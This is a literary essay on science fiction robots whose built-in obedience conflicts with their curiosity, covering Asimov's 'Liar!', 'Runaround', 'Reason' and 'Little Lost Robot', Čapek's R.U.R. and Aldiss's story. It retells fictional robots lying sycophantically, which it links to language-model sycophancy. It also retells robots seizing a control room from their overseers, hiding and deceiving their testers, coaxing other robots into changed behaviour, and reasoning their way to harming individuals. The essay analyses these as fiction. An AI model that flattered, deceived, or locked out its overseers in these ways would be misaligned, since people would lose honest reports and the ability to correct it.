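# Science fiction robots whose built-in obedience overrides their wish to learn from people

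## Which robots are these stories about?

Herbie is the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", a short story in Isaac Asimov's *The Complete Robot*. He finds people fascinating, and he reads romantic novels to help him understand what he sees in human minds. He also tells everyone what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them and his makers built him so that he cannot hurt a human being.

Herbie wants to understand people, but something built into him determines how he treats them, whatever he learns about them. Fiction has many obedient robots and many inquisitive ones, but far fewer like Herbie.

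Four terms help identify these robots. A compulsion is a disposition that a machine's makers build in and that the machine cannot reason or wish away. Authors often state it as a standing command, such as "serve and obey", which is the machine's directive. An order is a single instruction from a particular person at a particular time. Curiosity is the wish to find things out for their own sake, here mainly about people and from them.

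A machine belongs squarely to the group if it passes a test in three parts:

1. It has a compulsion that its makers put in.
2. It shows a wish to learn about people or from them.
3. When the wish and the compulsion conflict, the compulsion decides what the machine does.

Herbie fits the description because he is bound by a rule against harming people and is also curious about them. When Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist at the company that built him, brings him three physics books, he finishes them in half an hour, tells her that they bore him, and explains that he cares instead about "the interplay of human motives and emotions". The conflict between the rule and his curiosity appears in his lies. Roger Clarke (1993) gives the usual explanation for them in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*. Herbie takes the rule against harm to cover hurt feelings, so he gives people the answers they want instead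 of the correct ones.

The wish to learn is the hardest part of the test to judge. A robot does not qualify if it merely stores what it hears, or if it studies its owner only to serve him better. It also matters that the compulsion controls what the robot does and not what it thinks. Herbie, for example, can still read novels and know that he is lying.

### Robots without wants

The obedient artificial worker and the name "robot" both predate Asimov's stories. The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote his play *R.U.R.* in 1920. Prague audiences saw it early in 1921 and New York audiences in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. An English translation followed in 1923.

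Čapek credited the word "robot" to his brother Josef, a painter. Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) translates the newspaper article of December 1933 in which he told the story. He had thought of calling his artificial workers "Laboři" and found it too literal; Josef, at his easel with a brush in his mouth, told him to call them "Roboti". (Roger Clarke dates the word to a short story of 1918, which is hard to square with this account.)

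The word "robot" comes from the Czech "robota", which means forced labour, as the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in *We mark 100th anniversary of the word "robot"*. Robota was also a system in which peasants paid their rent in days of work, until the Austrian Empire abolished it after the revolutions of 1848. The word history *robot / android* quotes a complaint about it from John Paget, who wrote on Hungary and Transylvania in 1839. Paget thought it rewarded idleness, because the peasants owed a number of days and no fixed amount of work.

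In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the robots work until somebody blows the factory whistle. They are living creatures that the factory makes from an artificial paste. The general manager, Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that a man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for walks, but that the engineer who designed the robots left all this out because it doesn't help with weaving or counting. Domin then offers to have his typist, a robot named Sulla, cut open to prove that she is not human. Sulla doesn't object. She knows that she would "cease to move", and she cannot say whether she fears it. Another robot, Marius, is just as willing to take her to the dissecting room.

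The robots in the play obey because their designer gave them hardly any other drives, not because he gave them a compulsion that overrides the rest. Visitors come to preach to them about human rights, and the robots remember every word and do nothing about it. The one irregularity is a fit that the staff call "Robot's Cramp", in which a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers regard this as a mechanical fault and destroy the robot, but Helena thinks it may be a soul.

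Ten years later, at Helena's request, Dr. Gall, who runs the factory's physiological department, has secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly by raising their "irritability". Helena hoped that robots a little more like people would understand people better and not hate them. She had one of the new robots, Radius, put in the library so that he could read everything. He smashes the statues and tells her that he wants no master and would like to be master over people. By the end of the play the robots have killed every human they could find except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

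The change is clearest in the epilogue. Alquist tells a robot named Primus to take a young female robot to the dissecting room, the same order Marius was ready to carry out, and Primus threatens to kill Alquist. Primus is also curious. He has been poring over Alquist's book, which he believes holds the secret of life. By the time Čapek's robots want anything, they no longer obey, so none of them has both a curious mind and a working compulsion to obey.

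*R.U.R.* is weaker evidence than it may seem that inner lives make robots rebel. Gall believes that his alterations caused the revolt. Busman, the business manager, replies that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, and that people were bound to lose once they had built so many robots. Governments had also armed the robots and used them as soldiers. The play doesn't settle the argument, and Čapek said in a reply to his London critics that he was more interested in men than in robots. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, the English version of the 1920s also merged two robot characters into one and softened the ending. The English Radius may therefore speak lines that Čapek wrote for another character.

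### Robots as engineered products

Asimov wanted to get away from this plot. He recalls that by his late teens he had sorted the robot stories he read into two classes, Robot-as-Menace and Robot-as-Pathos, and that the menace stories bored him. On June 10, 1939, he began writing "Robbie", a Robot-as-Pathos story about a robot nursemaid and a little girl. While writing it, he began to see robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". Engineers build safety features into their products, so such a robot need not be a menace, and it need not be pitiable if it was designed for a particular job.

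Asimov worked out the safety features, called the Three Laws of Robotics, in 1940 with John W. Campbell, a science fiction writer and editor. They first appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround", in which two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stranded on Mercury with a robot that is behaving strangely. Powell goes over the laws aloud to find out why. The laws are listed in order of priority.

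Under the First Law, a robot must not hurt a person, and it must not stand by and let a person "come to harm" when it could prevent it. Under the Second Law, it must "obey the orders given it by human beings" unless obeying would break the First Law. Under the Third Law, it must "protect its own existence" unless doing so would conflict with the First or Second Law.

Roger Clarke describes some stark results of this ranking. Nobody can use a robot as an accomplice to murder or suicide, because the First Law outranks any order. But a robot appears to be bound to take itself apart if a person tells it to, because obedience outranks survival. Clarke says the Second Law makes robots slaves.

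None of the Laws covers what a robot may think about or want to know, so Asimov could write robots that are both curious and bound by the Laws. Their curiosity need not be about people. In "Reason", a robot called Cutie wants to know where he came from and does not believe the engineers who tell him they built him.

There are two reasons to be cautious about treating the Laws as a design. First, Asimov needed them to go wrong. He remarked that they were just ambiguous enough to supply him with plots, and "harm", the word that traps Herbie, is a good example. Second, he did not always apply them, so a robot does not pass the test just because Asimov wrote it. He points out that "Sally", a story about cars with minds of their own, has no hint of the Three Laws. In "First Law", Donovan tells a tall tale about a robot that leaves him to die in a storm because it is busy protecting its own offspring.

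### Obedience that a robot cannot refuse

Unlike people, who can break the laws of a country, Asimov's robots cannot break theirs. The writer Frude, quoted by Clarke, explains that the circuits of the robot's brain physically prevent it. Within a few years of the first stories, the science fiction writer Lester del Rey was referring to "built-in unquestioning obedience" in robots as though readers would know what he meant.

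"Runaround" has a crude example of built-in obedience. Powell and Donovan find six old robots in the mining station, made when a ban on robots on Earth looked likely and the makers wanted to reassure the public. The makers had put what Powell calls "slave complexes" into them. When he tells one of these robots to follow him, it apologizes and stays where it is, because it cannot walk about unless a person is riding on its shoulders. The restriction is a nuisance to everybody, including the people it was meant to reassure, and the robot cannot choose to ignore it. Later, when Powell has climbed down and is collapsing in the heat, the same robot walks without a rider to rescue him and keeps coming when he orders it to stop, because the rule that it must protect people overrides both the riding restriction and the rule that it must obey orders.

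Obedience through fear works differently. In *R.U.R.*, after Radius smashes the statues, Gall examines him and threatens to send him to the stamping mill, where the factory grinds up faulty robots, saying it will hurt terribly. Radius trembles, then relaxes when Gall takes the threat back. The same threat would not affect Sulla, because fear can control a robot only if the robot has something it wants to keep. The control also lasts only as long as the threat is believable. Paget's idle peasants are a similar case, since they turned up because they had to and then did as little as they could.

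Habit and agreement are looser still. A servant who has always obeyed may one day stop, and a soldier may come to think his oath was a mistake, without anyone altering their brains. A machine under a compulsion in the strict sense can disobey only if someone alters it, as Gall altered the robots, or if a stronger compulsion opposes the first.

### Borderline cases

Three machines that often come up in discussions of obedient robots each fail at least one part of the test. Herbie is in the table for comparison.

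| Machine | Compulsion from its makers? | Wish to learn about people? | What happens in a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie, "Liar!" | Yes, he cannot harm people | Yes | The compulsion decides |
| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Yes, he must report accurately | Little | His design clashes with an order to keep a secret |
| Data, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* | None that overrides his judgement | Yes, very strong | He weighs the matter and chooses |
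| The humanoids, "With Folded Hands" | Yes, they must serve, obey and protect | None | No such conflict arises |

HAL is the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film of 1968. The film barely explains why he turns on his crew, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year does. HAL's design requires him to handle information truthfully, but his superiors have ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts he works with, and he cannot do both. This is a real conflict involving a compulsion, but the compulsion conflicts with an order rather than a wish to learn from people. HAL comes closest to showing curiosity about people in a film scene where he asks one of the astronauts, Dave Bowman, whether he has doubts about the mission. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on his psychology report on the crew, and HAL agrees.

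Data, an android who serves as a ship's officer, is nearly the opposite. He studies jokes, painting and friendship, and he would like to be more human. His maker gave him an ethical program, but he obeys his superiors mostly as the human officers do, because he has joined an organization with a chain of command and accepts it. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" he resigns when a scientist gets permission to take him apart, and in "Redemption II" he disobeys his captain during a military operation because he thinks the order is wrong. Herbie could not resign or disobey if doing so would harm a person.

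The humanoids in Jack Williamson's 1947 story protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. They watch their owners closely, but only to serve them.

Few works pass all three parts of the test, and a discussion limited to them would be mostly about Asimov, so this report also uses partial cases as comparisons. The humanoids have a compulsion but no curiosity, so the trouble in their story cannot come from a robot learning too much. Data is curious about people, and no compulsion overrides that curiosity. HAL is the most awkward comparison because he breaks down without wanting to learn anything, which complicates the view that Herbie's interest in people causes the trouble in his story.

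## How can a robot think freely and still be compelled?

Like HAL, the robot Speedy in Asimov's "Runaround" breaks down without being curious about anybody. Asimov explains Speedy's trouble in enough detail to show how a compulsion works. Each of the Three Laws sets up what Powell calls a potential, which the wording of the laws doesn't mention. A potential is the strength with which a law pushes a robot towards an act or away from it. When two laws conflict, the stronger potential determines what the robot does.

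### The robot who ran in circles

Powell and Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours, and the photo-cell banks that protect their station from the sun are failing. They need selenium to repair them, so Donovan has sent the robot Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back. Donovan follows his radio signal for two hours and marks the positions on a map, which shows that Speedy has gone around the pool four times in a rough circle.

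When the two men ride out to find him, Speedy staggers about, quotes Gilbert and Sullivan, and runs away. He seems to think they are playing a game. Powell eventually traces this behaviour to three causes:

1. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so his makers strengthened the Third Law in him. He avoids danger more than most robots do.
2. Donovan gave the order casually. He said that they needed some selenium, told Speedy where it was, and told him to go and get it. To Donovan this was a routine errand, so the Second Law potential was weak.
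3. Volcanic gas is seeping out near the pool. It contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron in that heat, and Speedy is mostly iron.

The danger grows as Speedy gets closer to the pool. At a certain distance, the danger pushes him back as hard as the order pulls him forward. This balance fixes his distance from the pool but not his position around it, so he circles. Powell thinks the balance has also put half the paths in Speedy's brain out of order, which would explain why he seems drunk. But Powell admits he is no robot specialist.

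Suppose the order always pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 12 divided by his distance from the pool. Asimov gives no numbers, so these are invented for illustration.

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Moves closer |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Stays at this distance |
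| 2 | 4 | 6 | Backs away |

A firmer order, with a strength of 6, would bring him in to distance 2, where the danger also pushes with a strength of 6. He would still have no selenium. With this formula, no order could bring him all the way to it, because the push grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Asimov's robots are not limited in this way, since Powell says that an order can normally send a robot into danger even at the risk of its existence.

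Speedy is no longer taking orders, so the men cannot strengthen the pull. Donovan suggests strengthening the push instead. They throw jars of oxalic acid onto the ground behind Speedy, where the heat breaks the acid down and releases more carbon monoxide. If this raised the 12 in the formula to 20, the balance would move out to distance 5. Speedy runs towards the men, but the gas drifts away and he returns to his old circle. Powell realises that even seven tons of acid would not have helped, because changing either potential only moves the point of balance, and that they need a law that outranks both.

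Powell therefore walks out into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for about twenty minutes, and goes too far to get back by himself. Speedy takes one step toward him, then stops and recites a line from *Iolanthe*. The First Law breaks the balance only after Powell shouts that he is dying, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Powell had expected this, but he had not been certain that the First Law would work on a robot in Speedy's condition.

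Donovan then sends Speedy for selenium again, this time to a different pool and with orders to get it at all costs, and Speedy is back in forty-two minutes. Because both the pool and the order changed, the men never find out whether a firm order would have been enough at the first pool.

Roger Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should be able to recognise a deadlock and escape it by choosing arbitrarily or by moving a short distance and reconsidering. A short move might save the donkey, since one pile would then be nearer, but it would not save Speedy, because at distance 3.5 the order would outweigh the danger and pull him back in, and at 2.5 the danger would push him back out. Speedy would have to choose one course and stick to it, as some robots in Asimov's later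 novels do.

### What counts in the balance

Hardly anything Speedy knows or wonders about affects this balance. The danger he perceives does, because it strengthens the Third Law potential. But recognizing that his circling is pointless would not let him stop, and curiosity about the pool or the two men would not change either potential, so it would not change what he does.

Donovan never told Speedy that he and Powell would die without the selenium. If he had, the First Law would presumably have made Speedy go through the gas on his first trip. A robot's knowledge can therefore greatly affect its behavior, but only if it concerns something that one of the laws covers.

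"Runaround" also shows that the laws are ranked less strictly than their wording suggests. As written, even a casual order should outrank self-protection, but in the robot Speedy a strong Third Law (self-protection) balances a weak Second Law (obedience). Clarke concludes that the laws are not absolute and that their force varies with a robot's programming, experience and previous orders. In one of the later novels, robots on planets other than Earth have a stronger Third Law and would question an order to destroy themselves.

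### The robot who did not believe in Earth

Speedy has little time for reflection, but the robot in "Reason" (1941) spends nearly all his off-duty time on it. Powell and Donovan have assembled this robot, QT-1 or Cutie, to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. Powell calls him the first robot to show curiosity about his own existence.

Cutie refuses to accept anything on authority, so he works out his origins from first principles. He starts with the one thing he is sure of, that he exists because he thinks. He also considers it self-evident that no being can create a being superior to itself. He is made of strong metal, never loses consciousness, and uses electricity with almost no waste, while people are soft, need sleep, and get their energy inefficiently from food. He concludes that people cannot have made him and that his maker must be more powerful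 than he is. The best candidate he can find is the station's Energy Converter, which everyone on board serves and which he calls the Master.

The trouble lies in the premise about superior beings, which Cutie never questions. Powell sees this and complains that anybody can prove anything by logic if he picks the right postulates. Evidence doesn't help either, because Cutie has an answer to all of it:

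- Powell shows him the stars through a window. Cutie sees a black material with bright dots on it.
- Powell points out that a telescope turns some of the dots into disks and reveals many more of them. Cutie says that the disks are magnified to help aim the beams, and that the extra dots are an optical illusion.
- The men build another robot while he watches. He replies that they only put together parts that the Master had created.
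- They tell him to read the books in the library. He has read them all, and thinks that the Master supplied them for people, who cannot reason and need a simple story.

Cutie had earlier promised to keep reasoning until he reached the truth, but his curiosity stops at the purpose of his own job. When Donovan asks him what the energy beams are for, he says that some things are not for him to look into, and that in this matter he only wants to serve.

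He soon converts the other robots to his new religion, and they stop obeying the two men. After Donovan spits on part of the machinery, the robot bars both men from the control room. Meanwhile, an electron storm is heading for the beam that points at Earth. The robot is alone at the controls and doesn't believe Earth exists, and a tiny error in aiming could burn hundreds of square miles.

After the storm, Cutie shows Powell the records of the beam, which strayed from its target by no more than a hundredth of the error Powell had feared. Powell has never seen anyone handle a storm so well. Cutie has no idea what Powell means by a receiving station on Earth, and believes he kept the dials steady because the Master wanted them steady.

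### Do Cutie's beliefs matter?

Donovan still thinks they can't trust the station to a robot who doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks whether Cutie can run it, and Donovan admits that he can. "Then what's the difference what he believes!" says Powell. He even suggests sending new robots to Cutie to learn the religion before they take over other stations, and he doesn't warn his replacement before leaving. Donovan, though, says he won't feel right until he has seen Earth and felt the ground under his feet.

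According to Powell, the First Law governs Cutie whether he knows it or not. A steady beam keeps people safe, and Cutie is convinced he can hold it steadier than the men can. He must therefore keep them away from the controls, even though they have ordered him to obey.

This doesn't fit well with "Runaround", where a law takes effect when the robot perceives danger. Cutie thinks there is nobody on Earth, so he perceives no danger to anyone there. The mismatch may partly arise because Asimov published "Reason" a year before he set out the Three Laws in full, so he may have added Powell's explanation when he revised the story for a book.

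Powell also mentions a simpler explanation, that Cutie follows the dials, which were all that Powell and Donovan ever followed. Clarke suspects that Asimov's robots have an unstated extra law, ranked below the others, that makes them do the work they were designed for. Such a law would keep Cutie at his dials whatever he believed about Earth.

If that is right, Cutie's beliefs are harmless only as long as the dials are accurate. A human operator who saw a strange reading could check it against what he knew about Earth, but Cutie would have nothing to check it against. If people on Earth asked him to switch off the beam because the receiving station was on fire, he would probably treat the message as another of their illusions. The storm was a hard test of his skill, but it did not reveal this weakness because his instruments worked throughout.

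Cutie's beliefs also matter at the end of the story, when Powell and Donovan leave. He thinks their service is over and that they are going to their "dissolution". He is sorry, but he lets them go because he believes it is the Master's will. Since the First Law also covers harm through inaction, Cutie must either think that dissolution is not harm or think that he cannot prevent it. Clarke notes that in Asimov's stories the First Law does not operate when a robot knows it is powerless to help. Cutie would have let the two men go even if he had been right about their dissolution, so they are safe only because he is wrong.

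Clarke takes a less cheerful view of the story than Powell does, using it as an example of people who hand control to a robot and cannot get it back. Powell and Donovan try arguments, evidence and threats but cannot get back into the control room, and they are lucky that Cutie is good at his job.

### Machines with nobody to obey

In *But Who Can Replace a Man?*, Aldiss (1958) imagines obedient machines that suddenly have no people to give them orders. The story first appeared in the June 1958 issue of *Infinity Science Fiction*, according to Danielson in *Reading, Short And Deep #047*.

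The machines have brains ranked from class one, the best, to class ten. One morning a field-minder, a huge farming machine with a class-three brain, goes to collect seed potatoes and finds the warehouse locked. The machine that unlocks it has had no orders that day, and neither has any other machine on the farm. A small clerical machine called the penner works out that the people must have broken down, since somebody would quickly have replaced a broken machine. The radio operator, which has a class-two brain, passes on the news that everybody has died of a "diet deficiency". The field-minder asks what that means, and the penner doesn't know.

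A group of machines then leaves the farm, led by the radio operator. The operator announces that they will find a city and rule it, which will be better than being ruled by man. The penner adds that it would be better if people never came back. The machines act as if they mean it. They crush the unlocker because it follows them without instructions, and they abandon two companions who can no longer travel. When they hear that a few people are still alive in the mountains, a digging machine called the quarrier says that people are more dangerous than machines and mentions its supply of nuclear explosives.

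In the mountains they meet a naked, starving man beside a stream. He tells them to get him food. They call him "Master" and promise to do it immediately.

The robots' plans had lasted for days only because nobody had given them an order. In the terms used for Speedy, the pull of the order had been zero, and they had mistaken this for freedom. One short sentence from a man who could not have forced them to do anything was enough to restore that pull.

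Aldiss does not describe anything like the Three Laws, so the machines may obey out of habit. A built-in compulsion seems more likely, because they argue about everything else but all agree at once to obey. The penner was the keenest to be rid of people and might have been the best test, but it is one of the companions the others abandoned, so it never meets the man.

Aldiss's machines do not fit the group as well as Cutie does, because they show little wish to learn about people, but the beginning of the story makes them a useful comparison. The field-minder has just finished turning the soil of a two-thousand-acre field. The soil is worn out, like the soil all over Earth, and the field ought to lie fallow for a while, but the field-minder "had other orders". Aldiss seems to be describing the scene as the machine sees it, so it probably knows that the land needs rest, but it ploughs the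 field anyway. According to the radio operator, exhausted soil led to the diet deficiency that killed almost everyone.

A compulsion that stops a machine from acting on its mistakes will also stop it from acting on what it gets right. Cutie has a false belief about Earth, and his compulsion keeps people safe from it. The field-minder apparently has a true belief about the soil, but its orders keep that belief from helping the people who depend on the field.

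The starving man may now pay for this a second time. He is relying on machines that helped to ruin the land, and they have just destroyed the one that held the keys to the seed store. (The quarrier could presumably break down the door.)

### Applying a law takes judgement

Clarke argues that a robot's compulsion cannot be fully separated from its reasoning, because the robot has to use judgement before it can apply any law. It has to decide whether it is looking at a person or another robot, whether the person is giving an order or just making a remark, and what counts as harm.

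In Asimov's first robot story, the robot nursemaid Robbie sees a tractor about to hit Gloria, the little girl he looks after. He snatches her up without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. On a strict reading of the First Law, he has injured a human being, but he saved her life because he judged that losing her breath would harm her less than being run over. Clarke points out that almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so a robot that could not make such judgements would be useless.

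A robot can also judge badly while obeying perfectly. Clarke describes a story in which a man tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly" during an important experiment. The robot, much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the controls. It had no wish to disobey, but it didn't understand what the man meant, and a stronger compulsion to obey would not have helped.

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it to somebody. The drinker dies of poisoning. Neither robot has broken the First Law in practice, because neither knew it was causing harm. One character complains that the law's makers left out important words, since it really forbids robots only from doing what they know will harm people.

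This limits the lesson of "Reason". The compulsion made Cutie's false beliefs harmless because they were about where he came from and what lay outside the window, and he could do his job without being right about either. The compulsion can't prevent harm when the robot is wrong about what is in the glass, because the First Law has no effect there unless the robot knows the truth.

Mistakes about who is human can be just as serious. Clarke notes that a designer could define "human" narrowly for a robot, by skin colour or accent, for instance. The law's wording would stay the same, and the robot would still be unable to harm anyone it recognised as human, but everyone else would lose the law's protection.

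In *Robots and Empire*, two of Asimov's robots wonder whether robots, like people, could change the laws by changing definitions. The idea conflicts so badly with their compulsion that at first they cannot finish the sentence. Later one of them concludes that humanity as a whole matters more than any single person, and that there must be a law above the First that forbids robots to harm humanity. A human roboticist objects that a robot can see an injury to a person but not to "humanity". The robots adopt the new law anyway. They still care about harm, but their own reasoning now allows them to hurt someone if they believe it will protect everyone else.

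## What happens when an obedient robot learns about people?

The robots of *Robots and Empire* had to put a new law above the First before they could let themselves hurt anyone. In three of Asimov's short stories, robots change what the laws make them do without adding a new one. They learn something that changes what a word in the law covers, and their compulsion to obey then makes them act on the new meaning. The word is "harm" in "Liar!" (1941) and "human being" in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). "Little Lost Robot" (1947) fits this pattern less neatly. In that story, one robot persuades sixty-two others that the First Law does not require them to attempt a rescue.

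### Why Herbie reads novels

Herbie can read minds because something went wrong on the assembly line at U.S. Robots, the company that built him. Only four people there know about it: Susan Calvin; Alfred Lanning, the director; Peter Bogert, a mathematician; and Milton Ashe, a young technician. Ashe found out when he realised he had been holding a conversation with the robot without speaking.

Herbie prefers novels to physics books because he finds physics easy and human minds difficult. Ashe says he is also brilliant at mathematics, but Herbie tells Calvin that he can't understand everything he sees in people's minds, because his own has so little in common with them.

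Calvin shouts that she is only a specimen to Herbie, "an interesting bug" spread out for inspection. He cowers and pleads that he wants to help. His curiosity and his wish to help are hard to separate, since anything he learns about a person's feelings also shows him what would hurt them. An ordinary robot would catch a falling child but might not notice a disappointed one. Herbie can see disappointment, so the First Law, though worded the same, covers more kinds of harm for him than for any other robot.

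### Good news for everybody

In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", Susan Calvin is thirty-eight and secretly in love with her colleague Milton Ashe. Herbie, a mind-reading robot, knows this but hasn't told anyone, since no one has asked him. When he offers to tell Calvin what Ashe thinks of her, she says she doesn't want to know and orders him to keep quiet. He tells her anyway that Ashe loves her, and that the pretty blonde who visited the plant six months earlier was only his cousin. Calvin says this is exactly what she used to pretend to herself. She takes it as proof and starts wearing lipstick.

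Taken literally, the Second Law required Herbie to stop talking when Susan Calvin told him to. But the First Law takes priority over the Second, and he could see that she was in pain and that she did want to hear what he had to say. The better he reads people, the less their orders bind him, because he can always see the wish behind an order.

Bogert comes next and shows Herbie some doubtful calculations about the cause of the mind-reading. Herbie says that he sees no mistake and that Bogert is the better mathematician. Bogert then asks, with some embarrassment, whether Lanning is thinking of resigning. Herbie says that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

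Lanning, who has been arguing with Bogert about those same calculations, spends a morning testing Herbie. This time Herbie works the problem through and reaches Lanning's conclusion, siding with him against Bogert. Herbie has now backed both mathematicians, though at least one of them is wrong. But when Lanning asks him what went wrong during his assembly, Herbie claims not to know. Calvin later works out that he says this because it would hurt Lanning's pride to have a machine solve what he could not.

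This habit of telling people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy when language models do it, works only until people compare what they have been told. Ashe tells Calvin that he is buying a house and marrying the visitor. She stumbles up to Herbie's room, where he tries to convince her that she is dreaming. His first lie has forced him to tell a much worse one, and she recognizes both as lies.

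Then Lanning and Bogert burst in, quarrelling over the supposed resignation. Each wants Herbie's support. Herbie can please one listener at a time, but these two want opposite answers, so he falls silent and only shakes his head faintly.

### Calvin's dilemma

Calvin asks the men what kind of harm the First Law forbids. "Any kind," says Bogert, and she asks whether that includes hurt feelings, deflated egos and blasted hopes. Lanning starts to object that a robot would know nothing about such things, then stops mid-sentence.

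She then turns on Herbie, who admits that he does know what went wrong in his assembly. Lanning and Bogert order him to explain. He refuses, because he can see that underneath they don't want the answer from a machine. Calvin builds her attack on this refusal. Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. Herbie must not hurt people, either by what he does or by what he fails to do.
2. If he gives the solution, he hurts Lanning and Bogert, who lose face to a machine.
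3. If he withholds the solution, he hurts them too, because they want it and know that he has it.
4. He must either give it or withhold it.
5. Whatever he does, therefore, he breaks the First Law.

She keeps repeating this as he backs away. He drops to his knees, screams and collapses, and she tells the men that he will never speak again.

A person who thought both answers would be cruel could say nothing, but the law also forbids Herbie to let people come to harm by failing to act, so his silence counts as harm too. Lanning offers to leave the room so that Herbie can tell Calvin alone, but Herbie replies that the two men would still know where the answer came from. He can't plead ignorance, as he did with Lanning earlier, because Calvin has just made him admit what he knows. She also created half of the dilemma by speaking, since withholding the solution did the men very little harm while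 neither of them knew there was anything to withhold.

Speedy circles a pool on Mercury because the Second and Third Laws conflict, and Powell frees him by invoking the First Law, which outranks both. Herbie can't be freed this way because his conflict is within the First Law, the highest of the three.

Calvin's argument has a gap. She shows that telling and not telling both hurt, but not that they hurt equally. If one hurt less, Herbie could choose it. Clarke quotes rules for such cases from Asimov's later novels, though Herbie seems to have none of them. Harm from acting generally counts for more than harm from failing to act, which would let Herbie keep silent. A robot also prefers truth to untruth when the harm is about equal, which might have made him honest with Calvin about Ashe. Even an exact tie wouldn't necessarily have stopped him, because the robots in those novels break ties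 arbitrarily, as Speedy needed to do.

Logic may not fully explain Herbie's breakdown. A few minutes earlier, he had faced two men whom no answer could satisfy, and he had only gone quiet. He breaks down when Calvin advances on him and he can't shut out what she feels. He begs her to close her mind because it is "full of pain and frustration and hate". His First Law covers feelings, so her rage counts as an injury that he caused and can't repair. She also means to destroy him. When Lanning accuses her of doing it on purpose, she answers that Herbie deserved it.

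### A robot with half a law

Herbie could have stayed silent, and probably sane, if his makers had left out the half of the First Law about inaction. In "Little Lost Robot" they leave it out of a dozen robots built for a research station called Hyper Base.

Scientists at the base sometimes have to stand briefly in weak gamma radiation. This doesn't harm them, but gamma rays can destroy a robot's brain. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to drag the scientists out, and stronger fields wrecked the robots on the way. When the staff argued that a person could safely stay in the field for half an hour, the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour. Ordering the robots to keep out didn't work, because the First Law outranks orders. So the government had U.S. Robots build a few of its NS-2 robots, or Nestors, with a First Law that forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them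 to prevent harm.

The company kept this from Calvin, who is appalled when she hears of it. She describes how a Nestor could get around the shortened law. It could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the law if it knew it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and do nothing.

The trouble starts when Gerald Black, a young physicist, loses his temper with a robot called Nestor 10. Black finds the Nestors curious, calm and annoying. They tell him when they think he is wrong, although all they know about his subject is what the staff have taught them. Nestor 10 keeps asking him to repeat an experiment that he gave up a month ago. One morning, when Black has broken some equipment and lost five days of work, the robot asks again. Black swears at him at length and tells him to go lose himself.

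Nestor 10 obeys by hiding on a cargo ship among sixty-two new Nestors that look exactly like him but have the complete First Law. All sixty-three robots deny having worked at the base.

Nestor 10 is more curious about physics than about people, but he wants a person to teach him, and a single order puts an end to that. Bogert, who rather admires the robot's hiding place, thinks obedience explains everything he does afterwards. Bogert reasons that the man with the most authority over Nestor 10 gave the order as forcefully as possible, and that a robot will naturally protect its ability to carry out such an order. Calvin believes the robot also resents the insult. In her view, all robots sense that they are superior to people, and only the First Law keeps them submissive. Nestor 10 has only half of that law.

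Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, emphasises the crowd of similar robots in which Nestor 10 hides. To hide there, he has to think of himself as one of a group and not only as the servant of one man. Calvin's tests support this, because Nestor 10 defeats them by paying attention to what the other robots will do.

### How Calvin finds him

Calvin begins by interviewing all sixty-three robots, which takes five hours. Bogert compares their wording and the speed of their replies, and finds nothing unusual. Calvin would gladly destroy them all, but Bogert refuses because each robot costs thirty thousand dollars.

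She then has a man sit in a chair while a heavy weight falls towards him, and a force beam knocks the weight aside at the last moment. Ordinary Nestors can't stop themselves from rushing to help, even after they have seen that the man is safe, whereas Nestor 10 is free to stay in his seat. All sixty-three robots jump up all ten times. Bogert had hoped surprise would make Nestor 10 slow on the first drop, but he copies the others perfectly.

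For the next test, Calvin puts electric cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots that touching them means death, though the current would actually cut out as soon as a robot stepped on a cable. Ordinary Nestors should go forward anyway, because they must put a person's safety above their own. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anybody and no order to move, so he should protect himself by sitting still. When the weight falls, none of the robots move.

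When Calvin questions the robots one by one, they all give the same reason. If they had died on the cables, the weight would have crushed the man anyway, and someone else might later have been harmed because there was no robot to save him. Somebody suggested this while they were talking the night before, and it sounded reasonable, but they can't remember who it was.

The makers had not changed the First Law in these sixty-two robots. A day earlier, as far as Calvin knew, it would have driven them into the cables. Since then, the only change was that they had heard a decent argument about when a rescue is worth attempting. It fits the rule that the First Law doesn't apply when a robot knows it can't help. But the robot who made the argument needed them to stay seated because he couldn't make himself get up.

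Calvin's last test depends on what Nestor 10 has learned at the base. Bogert sees the robots separately and tells each that gamma rays, which would kill it instantly, will lie between it and the person in danger. He adds that if it detects the radiation, it may as well stay where it is. The robots then go to their places without a chance to talk. Calvin sits in the chair as the person in danger, and Black floods the space between her and the robots with infrared, which is harmless heat.

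An ordinary Nestor can detect radiation but can't identify it, so sixty-two robots assume that the rays are the deadly ones and stay seated. Nestor 10 recognises infrared because the staff taught him the physics. He sees that the way is safe, expects the others to run forward, and takes two steps before he realises that they are still seated.

Calvin says afterwards that the robot forgot, or didn't want to remember, that other robots might know less than people do. The others hadn't had the lessons that let him see through her trick.

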